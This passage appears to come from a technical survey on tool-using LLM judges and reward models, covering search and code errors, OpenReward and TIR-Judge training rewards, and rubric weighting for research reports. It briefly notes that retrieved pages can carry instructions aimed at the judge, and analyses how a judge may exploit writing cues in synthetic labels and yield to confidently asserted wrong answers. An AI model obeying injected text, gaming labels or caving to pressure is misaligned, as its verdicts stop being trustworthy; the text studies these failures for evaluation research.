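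A tester can find the source of the variation by repeating the judgments on a frozen index and then on the live web. The frozen runs show how much the judge varies by itself, and any extra variation in the live runs comes from the search. Saving the retrieved passages with each verdict lets a reader see the judge's evidence even if the pages change later.

### Errors in finding evidence

Most of the measurements in this part come from search agents, which are models that answer questions by searching. A judge starts with a claim to check rather than an open question, so its search is usually narrower. Judges can make the same kinds of error as search agents, but probably at different rates.

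A query that repeats the mistake in a claim can bring back pages that seem to confirm it. If a claim says the Suez Canal opened in 1859, a search for "Suez Canal 1859" will find plenty of pages, because digging began that year. A more neutral query, such as "Suez Canal opening date", is less likely to mislead. The usual remedy is to send several differently worded queries. Some judges in the survey also gather arguments for and against a claim, then keep looking if neither side is clearly stronger.

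Asking for more results per query is a weaker remedy. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) planted a wrong answer in the conversation, then gave two search agents 20 results per search instead of five. The agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents that contained the answer, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy ran from −5.0 to 6.0, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

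One reason is that agents do not always open the right page. In another experiment, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results, showing its title and a 500-character preview. The agents often left it unopened. When the researchers gave the model the decisive passage directly, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than when they gave it an unhelpful passage.

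Those gains are larger than a developer should expect in ordinary use. The experiment covered only 25 or 26 questions per model, all of which the model had previously answered wrongly. Still, they suggest a simple way to improve judges, which is to have the system automatically open the top pages and pick out the passages relevant to the claim, so that the judge doesn't have to decide from a preview.

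To see what models do when a search finds nothing relevant, Pagadala and colleagues turned off search and supplied passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer. In most cases the conversation also included a wrong answer. The table shows how often four models declined to answer. In the last column, the passages did include the answer.

| Model | Declined with no answer in the passages | Declined with the answer in the passages |
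|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 41.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Nemotron gave a definite answer nearly every time, whether or not it had any basis for one. The standard remedy is to let the judge answer "inconclusive", but this won't help much if the model hardly ever does so. Developers should test how often a model gives that answer before choosing it as a judge.

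A judge that may decline cases needs two figures to describe its performance, the share of cases it decides and its accuracy on those cases. If it decides 60 of 100 cases and gets 54 right, its accuracy is 90% on the cases it decided, but it has settled only 54% of all cases correctly. You et al. recommend reporting both figures for judges that inspect files or software, and the same practice makes sense for claim checkers.

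### Errors in using evidence

A search can also return an inaccurate page, and in tests by Kumar and his co-authors, a wrong document led to many more false alarms. Developers can reduce this risk by filtering out sites with poor records and preferring original documents, such as a company's accounts or the paper that first reported a result. But a strict filter may exclude the only page about an obscure subject if that page is on an obscure site.

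Several pages that agree may all have copied one source, and identical wording is a sign that they did. If two independent pages each have a 10% chance of getting a date wrong, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, but if the second page copied the first, the chance is still 10%. A judge that counts matching pages will therefore overestimate the strength of its evidence unless it checks where the pages got their information.

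Retrieved text can also contain instructions aimed at the judge. You et al. note this risk for judges that have access to search engines and other outside systems.

A model can have the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages that contained the answer, along with a wrong answer the same model had given earlier. When the wrong answer was presented confidently as the assistant's own, Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower than with the passages alone. When a user insisted that the wrong answer was right, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. When gpt-oss lost a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

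A judge is in a somewhat similar position, because the response it reads may confidently state a false claim. The comparison is closest when the judge and the policy come from the same model family and tend to make the same mistakes. It is looser otherwise, because the wrong answers in the experiment were always the model's own.

Hiding the claim at first could reduce the pressure. A model could read the passage, answer the question "When did the canal open?", and only then compare its answer with the response. The judge can also quote the sentence that supports its verdict, which lets someone else catch a misreading. Neither method helps if the passage is wrong.

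### Errors in test code

Xu and colleagues counted the errors that occurred when their judges ran code. Qwen3-8B with a code tool but no extra training had a syntax error rate of 4.95%. The rate was 1.20% for the version of TIR-Judge trained without a teacher model.

These errors are easy to notice because Python returns an error message, and the judge can then correct the code. A program that runs without errors but tests the wrong thing is more dangerous. In the letter example, TIR-Judge's code counted only capital Os, which did no harm because both letters had more than 40. If Response B had contained 38 capital Os and five lowercase ones, the code would have reported too few, although most readers would count 43.

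If a user asks for a report of at most 5,000 words, a program that checks the length has to either include or leave out the headings, tables and references. Two programs that treat these differently can each count correctly and still disagree by hundreds of words. For common requirements, a developer can write the test once, try it on examples with known answers and give it to the judge. For unusual ones, the judge can write its own code and first run it on a short text where the right count is obvious.

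Giving a judge a code tool can make it less accurate. When Qwen3-8B scored responses separately on a set with checkable instructions, being able to run code lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 34.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 63.9% to 73.5% on the same set. Syntax errors, at a rate of about 5%, are probably too rare to explain Qwen3-8B's drop, and bad tests or poor use of the results are more likely causes. The best-known remedy is training, which raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge to between 77.8% and 83.0%, depending on the version.

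### Stopping too early or searching too long

A judge has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Judges in the survey stop when several evaluators agree, when the verdict no longer changes or when the evidence seems sufficient. You et al. point out that none of these signals shows that the judge's confidence is justified. For example, several evaluators can agree because they all read the same misleading page.

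A judge may have to stop before it has checked every claim in a long report, so its verdict should list the claims it checked. A developer can also require at least one search for each claim that matters to the conclusion, so that the judge doesn't rely only on what it learned in training.

Searching too long can reduce accuracy as well as waste money. Xie and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini 1,188 questions and let it make between 0 and 19 rounds of searches. Half the questions were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. The model's accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. It became worse at recognizing unanswerable questions as it searched more.

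Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. It also made some models worse at declining unanswerable questions, though the effect was small for most of those tested. Hermes3-3B, a small model, correctly declined 60.8% of them without search but only 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell much less, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

A claim that no source can settle, such as a forecast for 2030, is the nearest equivalent of an unanswerable question for a judge. More searching turns up more pages about the subject, and the judge may mistake one of them for support. Xie and colleagues found that models did better when the retrieved text indicated that the question had no answer. A judge could look for such text, for instance by searching to see whether experts consider the matter unresolved.

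Models sometimes use up their tool calls before reaching a verdict. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, Nemotron used up its searches and returned no answer in 19 of 51 attempts, even though it already had the decisive passage. Xu and colleagues saw a related problem with code execution. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code, its pairwise accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.4% to 90.1%. They attribute such declines to excessive tool calls, which reached the limit and sometimes kept the model from finishing properly.

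Training that rewards only the final answer can encourage a judge to search excessively, but limiting the number of tool calls helps whatever the cause. When the judge reaches the limit, it should get one last turn without tools to give its verdict, and the system should record a missing verdict as inconclusive. For a long report, a limit per claim is safer than a single limit for the whole document, because one difficult claim could otherwise use up the searches meant for the others.

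## Training a reward model to choose its tools

Models often choose badly when to use a tool, but training can improve the choice. OpenReward (Hu et al., October 2025) learned when to search, and TIR-Judge (2025) learned to run code.

### How OpenReward reaches a verdict

OpenReward is a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained to choose the better of two answers. It has two search tools, one for a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and one for scientific papers from the online archive arXiv. The prompt recommends arXiv for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones. It also tells the model to ignore the length, style and order of the answers.

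A judgment goes like this:

1. The model writes a short comparison of the two answers.
2. If it wants evidence, it writes a search query. The system runs the search and inserts the results into the text.
3. The model reasons about the results and may search again with a different query. The prompt tells it to give up after two failed attempts.
4. It gives its final reasons and a single letter, A or B.

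In one published example, a user asks how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. Answer A is a short essay with examples, and Answer B is a numbered list of Greek, Ottoman, German, French and Italian influences. RM-R1, a reward model that reasons without tools, chose B for its clear structure. OpenReward searched Wikipedia for "foreign influences on Romanian culture", found material on Slavic influences and chose A, the answer labeled as better.

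The search probably contributed little to this verdict. OpenReward had written that A was more detailed before it searched, and it gave the same reason afterwards. Answer A also describes a New Year's soup of supposedly Ottoman origin, a detail a language model might invent, but OpenReward never looked it up. A judge can evidently search and reach the right verdict without checking the facts.

### Training pairs without human raters

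Training needs many pairs of long answers with a known winner. To avoid the cost of human raters, Hu and colleagues generated the pairs automatically. They took a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a scientific paper, and had a language model write a question that the document could answer. The same model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. They always labelled the answer written with the document as the winner.

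This method produced over 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. The test pairs cover 500 questions based on Wikipedia, 500 on scientific research and 1,000 on medicine. One model writes both answers in each pair, so neither has the advantage of coming from a more capable model. The method is also cheap enough to repeat in any field that has suitable documents.

During training, the prompt, including the question and both answers, was limited to 4,096 tokens. Two of these answers, at about 600 tokens each, fit easily, but one average LongJudgeBench response would not. OpenReward has therefore learned to compare answers of a few paragraphs. Judging whole research reports would require at least a longer limit and new training data.

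### How the reward works

After each practice judgment, OpenReward receives the reward

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool.

R_EM ("EM" stands for exact match) is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. R_tool is 1 if the model chose a suitable tool, presumably the one the prompt recommends for that kind of question, and 0 otherwise. The sign term is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the weight λ is 0.5. A correct verdict therefore earns 1.5 with a suitable tool and 1 without one, and a wrong verdict earns 0 even if the tool was suitable.

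R_tool depends on which tool the model chooses, not on what the search returns. If the model searches Wikipedia, ignores the results and guesses correctly, it still receives the full 1.5.

The training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model judges the same pair several times, five in OpenReward's case, and its random choice of words makes the runs differ. GRPO then compares each run's reward with the average for the group:

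A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A_i is the *advantage* of run i. Suppose the rewards of the five runs have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.68.

| Run | Verdict | Suitable search? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Yes | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 2 | Correct | Yes | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 3 | Correct | No | 1.0 | 0.29 |
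| 4 | Wrong | Yes | 0 | −1.18 |
| 5 | Wrong | No | 0 | −1.18 |

Training makes the text of runs 1 and 2 much more likely, run 3 slightly more likely, and runs 4 and 5 less likely. The advantage applies to the whole run, so if run 1 contained one useful query and one useless query, training would encourage both.

Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. The quantity that training tries to maximize is the average of

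min( ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL.

Here ρ_i is the probability of the run under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. OpenReward uses ε = 0.5, so once a good run has become 1.5 times as likely, increasing its probability further brings no benefit in that update. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, and β = 0.001 keeps the penalty for moving small.

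If all five runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about judging from the group. This happens on pairs so hard that every verdict is wrong, and on easy pairs once the model searches properly and gets them right every time.

### Why searching needs its own credit

Hu and colleagues also trained OpenReward with other versions of the reward. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the model largely stopped searching and its accuracy fell noticeably. The example above suggests why: without R_tool, runs 1 to 3 would each earn 1 and have the same advantage, 0.82, so a correct guess would count for as much as a correct verdict based on evidence. The model could still learn that searching helps, but only if runs with searches were correct more often, and searching may not improve accuracy much for a small model that does it badly.

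In another version, the model could earn credit for its choice of tool even when its verdict was wrong. This model searched too much in both training and testing. Suppose all five verdicts on a hard pair are wrong, but three runs include a suitable search. With λ = 0.5, those three runs would earn 0.5 and the other two would earn 0. The advantages would be 0.82 for the runs with searches and −1.22 for the others, so the model would learn to search more even though no search led to a correct verdict. Under the standard reward, all five runs would earn 0, so the model would not learn to search more from this group.

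The size of the tool credit seems to matter less than the condition attached to it. Average accuracy was 86.90% when λ was raised from 0.5 to 1 and 89.60% for the standard version in the same experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Rewarding only the verdict can make a model stop using its tools or, as described above, search excessively. The outcome probably depends on how the model behaves when training begins. If its early searches are clumsy, it may stop searching before it learns to search well. Some later systems address this by first showing the model examples of good tool use.

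### Results on its own test and elsewhere

OpenReward far outperformed every other judge on the 2,000 synthetic test pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge's choice matched the label. The average weights the three subjects equally.

| Judge | Search | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 75.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 51.33 |
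| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 77.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 53.00 |
| GPT-4o | No | 70.0 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 54.07 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 76.4 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 62.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 74.6 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 58.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 75.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 63.23 |
| RM-R1 | No | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 54.17 |
| RM-R1 trained on OpenReward's pairs | No | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.00 |
| OpenReward | Yes | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.33 |

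A search tool raised GPT-4o's accuracy by nearly nine points and DeepSeek's by less than two. OpenReward, a much smaller model, was 28 points more accurate than the best of the large models. But the large models were not trained on these pairs, and they used a different search procedure, based on the fact-checking toolkit FacTool.

OpenReward's lead almost disappears on tests that Hu and colleagues did not build. It scored 79.42% on PandaLM and 77.66% on RewardBench, an average of 78.54%. RRM-7B, a reward model of the same size without tools, averaged 78.14%, scoring 1.68 points lower than OpenReward on PandaLM and 0.88 points higher on RewardBench. OpenReward was trained on 27,000 examples, compared with 420,000 for RRM-7B. But both benchmarks consist mostly of short answers, many of which a judge can compare without looking anything up, so they are a weak test of searching and hardly test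 long-form judging.

Even the small lead is uncertain, because the other models' scores vary between papers. Xu and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter versions of RRM and RM-R1 on RewardBench and got 82.2% and 85.2%, whereas Hu and colleagues report 78.54% and 68.34%. Different ways of averaging cannot explain the 17-point gap for RM-R1, because its lowest score in any RewardBench category was 74.6% in the runs by Xu and colleagues. The two teams probably used different prompts, settings or portions of the benchmark. With the higher scores, RRM and RM-R1, which do not use tools, would both beat OpenReward on RewardBench and have a slightly higher average than OpenReward over the two benchmarks.

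### What OpenReward may have learned from its labels

OpenReward's labels record which answer the model wrote with the document. That answer is often the more accurate one, but not always, because a model can misread a document or answer correctly from memory. More importantly, having or lacking the document can change the writing in ways that let a reward model predict the label without checking any facts.

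In the paper's example of such a trace, the question is about using a classifier called Balanced Winnow to sort French literary texts by genre. Answer A opens with a statement that the provided information does not discuss the classifier, the genres or the texts, and then draws on general knowledge. Answer B opens with the DEFT 2014 challenge, the competition for which researchers built the system. Anyone who knew how the pairs were made could pick B from the first sentence of A. A model trained on thousands of pairs could learn to do the same, and it would do well on the test because the test pairs were made the same way.

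The paper does not show how many pairs contain such an obvious remark. Subtler signs could also reveal the answer, such as the number of specific names or a tendency to follow the structure of a single source.

The large models' low scores are another reason to doubt the labels. Without tools, all four large models in the study scored below 50% on the science questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 33% on the 1,000 medical questions, which is far too low to be chance. Reversing all its verdicts would have given about 67%, slightly more than RM-R1 achieved after training on the pairs. DeepSeek's verdicts must have tracked a real difference between the answers, but in the opposite direction from the labels. Perhaps the answers written from memory were broader, and DeepSeek rated broader answers higher. Some of the answers written from memory may also have been better. Human experts could check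 by judging a sample of the medical pairs without knowing which answer was written using the document.

OpenReward scored 91% on medicine, about the same as on the subjects for which it had a matching search tool. This is surprising because neither of its search tools covers a medical collection. Wikipedia covers a lot of medicine, so searching could explain some of this result, but so could clues in the writing.

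For the Wikipedia and science questions, a search may return the document the model used to write the question and the preferred answer. The judge then only has to pick the answer that resembles it. This is a proper use of evidence, but easier than judging a real research question, where the evidence may be spread over several conflicting sources.

The retrained RM-R1 provides a partial check on these concerns. After training on the same pairs without tools, it scored 68.00%, up from 54.17%. Clues in the writing and RM-R1's existing knowledge therefore brought it well above chance but far short of 91%. If the clues in every pair were as obvious as in the printed example, RM-R1 should have learned to use them and scored higher.

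However, RM-R1 and OpenReward differ in more than their tools. Hu and colleagues attribute RM-R1's lower score partly to limitations of its training method, so some of the 23-point gap could come from OpenReward's training being better at finding the clues. The version of OpenReward that earned no credit for searching is a closer comparison, because it had the same base model and data and largely stopped using its tools. Its accuracy fell, which suggests that searching helps.

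Three experiments would give a clearer answer:

- Train the same Qwen model by the same method with the tools switched off.
- Give the finished OpenReward irrelevant search results. If it still scores close to 91%, it is not relying on the evidence.
- Train a simple classifier on the answers alone, without the questions. Its accuracy would show how much the writing gives away.

A small study with human raters offers some support that doesn't depend on the synthetic labels. Three volunteers rated 30 judgments from each of the five test sets from 1 to 3. For factual correctness, OpenReward averaged 2.83, DeepSeek-V3.1 2.47 and RM-R1 1.73. The order is encouraging, but 30 cases per set is a small sample. The volunteers were well educated but not necessarily specialists, and the science and medical questions would be hard to rate without expertise.

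The evidence shows that a small model can learn to search while judging and that the form of the reward affects how much it searches. The 91% figure is best understood as accuracy at recognizing which answer was based on a document. It doesn't show that OpenReward would judge 91% of real pairs of long answers correctly.

### TIR-Judge and its training data

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge, which counted the letter O in the example above, to run Python code. They used two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. TIR-Judge can score one answer from 1 to 10, choose between two, or pick the best from a longer list, whereas OpenReward can only compare two answers.

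The training set of 26,361 examples mixes tasks that code can check with tasks that it cannot:

| Task | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,036 | 30% |
| Programming | 6,472 | 25% |
| General helpfulness | 4,000 | 15% |
| Other reasoning | 3,590 | 14% |
| Following precise instructions | 3,263 | 12% |
| Safety | 1,000 | 4% |

Many of the labels are more direct than OpenReward's. For each mathematics problem, the team collected answers from several models and compared them with the known solution to label which answer was correct. For precise instructions, such as a required number of words, a program checked which answer complied. The helpfulness and safety labels come from human raters, and the team kept a helpfulness pair only if one answer was clearly better. It also removed training questions that shared a run of eight words or word pieces with a test question.

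Judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning did poorly on other tasks. Training on the full mixture of data gave a judge practice both at using code and at working without it.

### A stricter reward

TIR-Judge's reward has three parts:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 · I[R_t = 1 and R_f = 1]).

R_c is 1 if the verdict is correct. When the judge scores answers separately, a verdict is correct if the preferred answer gets the higher score. R_t is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three tool calls. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format. The function I is 1 when both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 if R_t = R_f = 1 and 0.1 otherwise, while a wrong verdict earns 0.

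This reward is much harsher than OpenReward's. Suppose five runs produce two correct verdicts with clean code, one correct verdict with faulty code, and two wrong verdicts. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.22, 1.22, −0.67, −0.88 and −0.88. Training would make the third run less likely even though its verdict was right. In the OpenReward example, the correct run without a search had a positive advantage.

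The formula does not directly reward TIR-Judge for using code. A run without code contains no faulty code, so it can presumably earn the full reward. The judge has to learn to use code through the reward for correct verdicts. Learning to use a tool this way may be easier with code than with search, because search results still need interpretation.

On helpfulness and safety questions, R_f is 1 only if the judge uses no code. This rule fixes in advance which kinds of question need the tool, much as OpenReward's R_tool does. That simplifies training, but it would not suit research reports. A reader may want a report to be generally helpful and its percentages to be correct, and the rule would discourage a judge from checking the percentages.

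The training method is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It leaves out groups whose verdicts are all right or all wrong, because they offer nothing to compare. The judge also isn't trained to predict the output of its programs, because it might then memorize typical results and start inventing them.

### Training with and without a teacher

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge in two ways. They first trained one version, TIR-Judge-Distill, to imitate about 10,000 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that could also run code, keeping only judgments with the correct verdict. They then trained it further with the reward above.

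TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher. It began by practising and then went through these steps twice:

1. Judge each training example four times.
2. Keep the runs with a correct verdict, a valid format and working code. If several remain, keep only one, preferring a short run or one with few tool calls.
3. Train the original Qwen model to imitate the kept runs.
4. Practise again with the reward.

The model improved only modestly when it imitated its own best runs without the practice. With both imitation and practice, TIR-Judge-Zero did about as well as the version trained with a teacher. At 8 billion parameters, each version scored higher than the other on three of the six benchmarks for comparing pairs. A developer can therefore train such a judge without access to a stronger model, at least for tasks with labels as reliable as these.

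### Where code helped

The benefits were greatest on questions where a program can check the answer. The table shows how often three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model chose the better of two answers. The first five rows come from the PPE Correctness benchmark, and the last covers part of JudgeBench.

| Test questions | Qwen3-8B without code | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
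| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Knowledge (JudgeBench) | 65.4% | 64.1% | 66.0% |

Letting the judge run code without training it raised the average over the first five rows only from 65.5% to 65.7%, while training raised it to 75.7%. The trained judge improved by only about one point on graduate-level science and on knowledge questions, where a Python program cannot look up facts.

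TIR-Judge shows the same weakness when it has to pick the best of several answers. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 73.4%, close to the 76.5% of Claude Opus 4. It beat Claude at mathematics, 84.1% to 74.9%, but scored 64.8% on factual questions, where Claude scored 82.7%. Large models know more facts than small ones, and running code did not make up for that. The result on factual questions is probably TIR-Judge's most relevant one for judging long factual answers.

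The large improvement on precise instructions may come partly from training on examples similar to those in IFEval, since both use requirements that a program can check. On IFBench, which includes many requirements that a program cannot check, the improvement was smaller, from 61.3% to 68.9% for TIR-Judge-Zero. The version with a teacher reached 74.3%.

Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data in the same way but with code switched off, a comparison that is missing for OpenReward. The judge with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and precise instructions but slightly less accurate on chat and safety. The improvement on the first two is therefore at least partly due to the tool and not just to extra training.

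### Later systems

In 2026, developers have mostly applied this kind of training to narrower tasks. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use Python to check solutions to mathematics problems. The model checks each solution forward, by following the steps from the problem to the answer, and backward, by testing whether the answer meets all the conditions of the problem.

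This model receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for using tools. Before that stage, it was trained on 15,000 examples of checks that used tools and reached the right verdict, which is the other way to keep a model from abandoning tool use early. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, it chose correctly 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reasoning model of the same size without tools. On the easier problems of GSM8K, it scored 93.3%, below the 95.4% of a specialized model without tools.

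EAVer, the claim checker described above, is closer to judging long answers. Zheng and colleagues trained it by imitation rather than trial and error. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the claims in an answer and their correct labels, and had it write a full check using live searches. Automatic filters removed checks that gave away the labels, contradicted them or used too many searches, leaving 1,447 training examples. Without training or search, the underlying model had accepted about 89% of unsupported claims.

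The team then worked on cases where EAVer had found sufficient evidence but chosen the wrong label. They made 794 pairs of checks that were identical except for the labels, and trained EAVer to prefer the corrected version. The training applied only to the words "supported" and "unsupported", so it did not directly reward any change in how EAVer searches. About half the corrections changed "supported" to "unsupported" and the rest did the reverse, which kept EAVer from simply learning to reject more claims.

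EAVer's F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims averaged 73.43 on answers like those in its training and 74.05 on FaStFact-Bench. The best earlier checkers with search or task-specific training scored 70.55 and 69.32.

Training on individual claims has an advantage for longer texts because the model gets feedback on each decision. With OpenReward's method, the only feedback from a pair of answers is which one is better. If each answer were a report with 200 claims, it would be hard to tell from a correct verdict which of the judge's many searches had been useful. Each EAVer example has labels for about 13 claims. Someone has to supply those labels, though, and 13 claims is still far fewer than a research report contains.

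*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward model for judging whether a search agent's answer rests on evidence from its sources. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained first on examples and then with GRPO, and it reached 83.9% exact accuracy on the paper's own benchmark. Training prompts could be up to 28,672 tokens long, seven times OpenReward's limit and enough to hold two responses of LongJudgeBench's average length. The longer limit makes it possible to train on reports, but training still requires reliable labels.

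As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a repeat of OpenReward's or TIR-Judge's main tests. The survey by You and colleagues ran five judges of this general kind to fill gaps in a table of benchmark scores, and found that the benefits of such judges were uneven. Those runs help compare systems, but they do not check the scores that developers have already published. Given the 17-point disagreement over RM-R1, OpenReward's results in particular should be checked on new pairs of long answers, labelled by experts who have read the sources.

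## Scoring qualities that a lookup cannot settle

A report can be accurate and still fail its reader. Suppose a town council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. A report that gets every price right might still omit the cost of chargers (a failure of coverage), spend three pages on the history of batteries (relevance), list figures without explaining which ones should decide the matter (depth), leave the answer until page 14 (structure), or give the council nothing it could act on (usefulness).

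A judge cannot look these qualities up, so most judges score them with a rubric. The verdict then depends on who chose the criteria, how the judge checks them and how much each one counts.

### Where the criteria come from

*Autorubric* (2026) describes ResearcherBench, a test of 65 questions for which experienced AI researchers wrote 931 criteria, about 14 per question. Expert criteria take a lot of time to write. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResearchRubrics, a collection of 101 research questions, took over 2,800 hours of expert work, or about 28 hours per question.

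A language model can do the job far more cheaply. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes RACE, the scoring method of the benchmark DeepResearch Bench, in which a model writes and weights the criteria for each task, then scores the report relative to a reference report. Without a search tool, though, the model cannot write criteria about information it doesn't have, such as a grant for electric buses that the government announced last month.

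Some developers combine human and machine work. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark whose builders extracted 9,430 criteria automatically and then spent over 400 hours on expert review, roughly two and a half minutes per criterion. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write criteria that fit people's choices between reports. The model converged on about 13 criteria per question without being given a target number.

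*FinResearchBench II* (2026) writes its criteria without experts. It generates a large pool of candidate criteria for 104 financial questions, then keeps those that give consistent verdicts and separate good reports from bad. But if every system omits the cost of chargers, a criterion about chargers cannot separate their reports, so the second filter would remove it even though it describes the most important omission.

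Criteria can also come from documents, such as current web pages, a collection of expert reports or an encyclopedia.

The choice of criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared six handwritten checks with twelve written by a model. Both sets caught every flaw, but the handwritten set passed 95.8% of the correct reports and the generated set only 4.2%, so failing the generated set was almost no evidence that a report was flawed. Changing the judge model or rewriting the checklist as a paragraph made little difference.

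### Checking and weighting them

A judge can answer yes or no to each criterion, score a report on it, or compare two reports on it. *CompareDR* mixes these methods. It assesses evidence with 106 checks on single reports and 38 guidelines for comparing two. The judge assesses readability by comparing the full reports directly, which suits readability because it is easier to tell which of two reports reads better than to decide what a readability score of 7 means.

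The usual way to combine yes-or-no verdicts is a weighted sum, which Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write as

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K.

Here v_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w_k add up to 1. With equal weights, trivial criteria can together outweigh an essential one. In one of the paper's examples, a response that names the wrong capital of France scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

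Different sensible weights can produce different winners. Suppose a judge scores two reports on the bus question from 0 to 10. Report A covers nearly everything but explains little, while Report B covers less but reasons better.

| Dimension | Report A | Report B | Weights favouring coverage | Weights favouring depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Depth | 5 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
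| Clarity | 7 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A wins by 7.4 to 6.8 with the first set of weights, and B wins by 7.2 to 6.6 with the second. A's lead is always three times the coverage weight minus three times the depth weight, so the winner depends only on which of the two weights is larger. A search tool could help the judge score coverage more accurately, but the council would still have to decide which quality to value more.

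Yang and colleagues set the weights by asking a model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting every pair in both orders. They enter the answers in a table, counting the more important criterion in each pair as a fixed number of times as important as the other, and take the weights from the table's principal eigenvector. If the factor is 3 and three criteria have a clear order of importance, the weights are about 58%, 28% and 14%. When the answers contradict one another too much, they ask the model to reconsider them.

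This method raised agreement with human and other reference preferences by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights on six benchmarks. Asking a model for numerical weights changed agreement by −0.9 to 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues chose two settings separately for each benchmark, which may overstate their gains. The gains are also small, which suggests that weighting cannot make up for a poor list of criteria.

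Overlapping criteria have much the same effect as a badly chosen weight. If a rubric has separate criteria for "charger costs", "infrastructure costs" and "costs beyond the vehicles", one paragraph can earn credit three times. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore recommends removing redundant criteria and giving less weight to correlated ones.

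A rubric can also subtract points. According to *Dr.Credit* (2026), ResearchRubrics adds up the weights of all the criteria a report meets, including negative weights for faults, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the positive weights are 3, 2 and 1, and a misleading chart has a weight of −2. A report that meets the criteria weighted 3 and 2 but includes a misleading chart scores (3 + 2 − 2) / 6 = 0.5.

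### DeepResearchEval: a rubric for each task and a separate fact checker

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, generated research tasks from invented personas and kept 100 of them. To judge a report on one of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro works through five steps:

1. Start with four dimensions that apply to every task: coverage, insight, instruction-following and clarity.
2. Add one to three dimensions for this task. For a comparison of policies in different countries, it added "Metric Utility" and "Comparative Synthesis".
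3. Give each dimension d a weight W_d, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Write up to ten criteria for each dimension, with weights w_{d,c} that also add up to 1.
5. Read the report and give each criterion a score s_{d,c} from 0 to 10.

The quality score is

S = Σ_d W_d Σ_c w_{d,c} s_{d,c}.

A criterion with a weight of 0.4 in a dimension with a weight of 0.25 therefore counts for 10% of the total.

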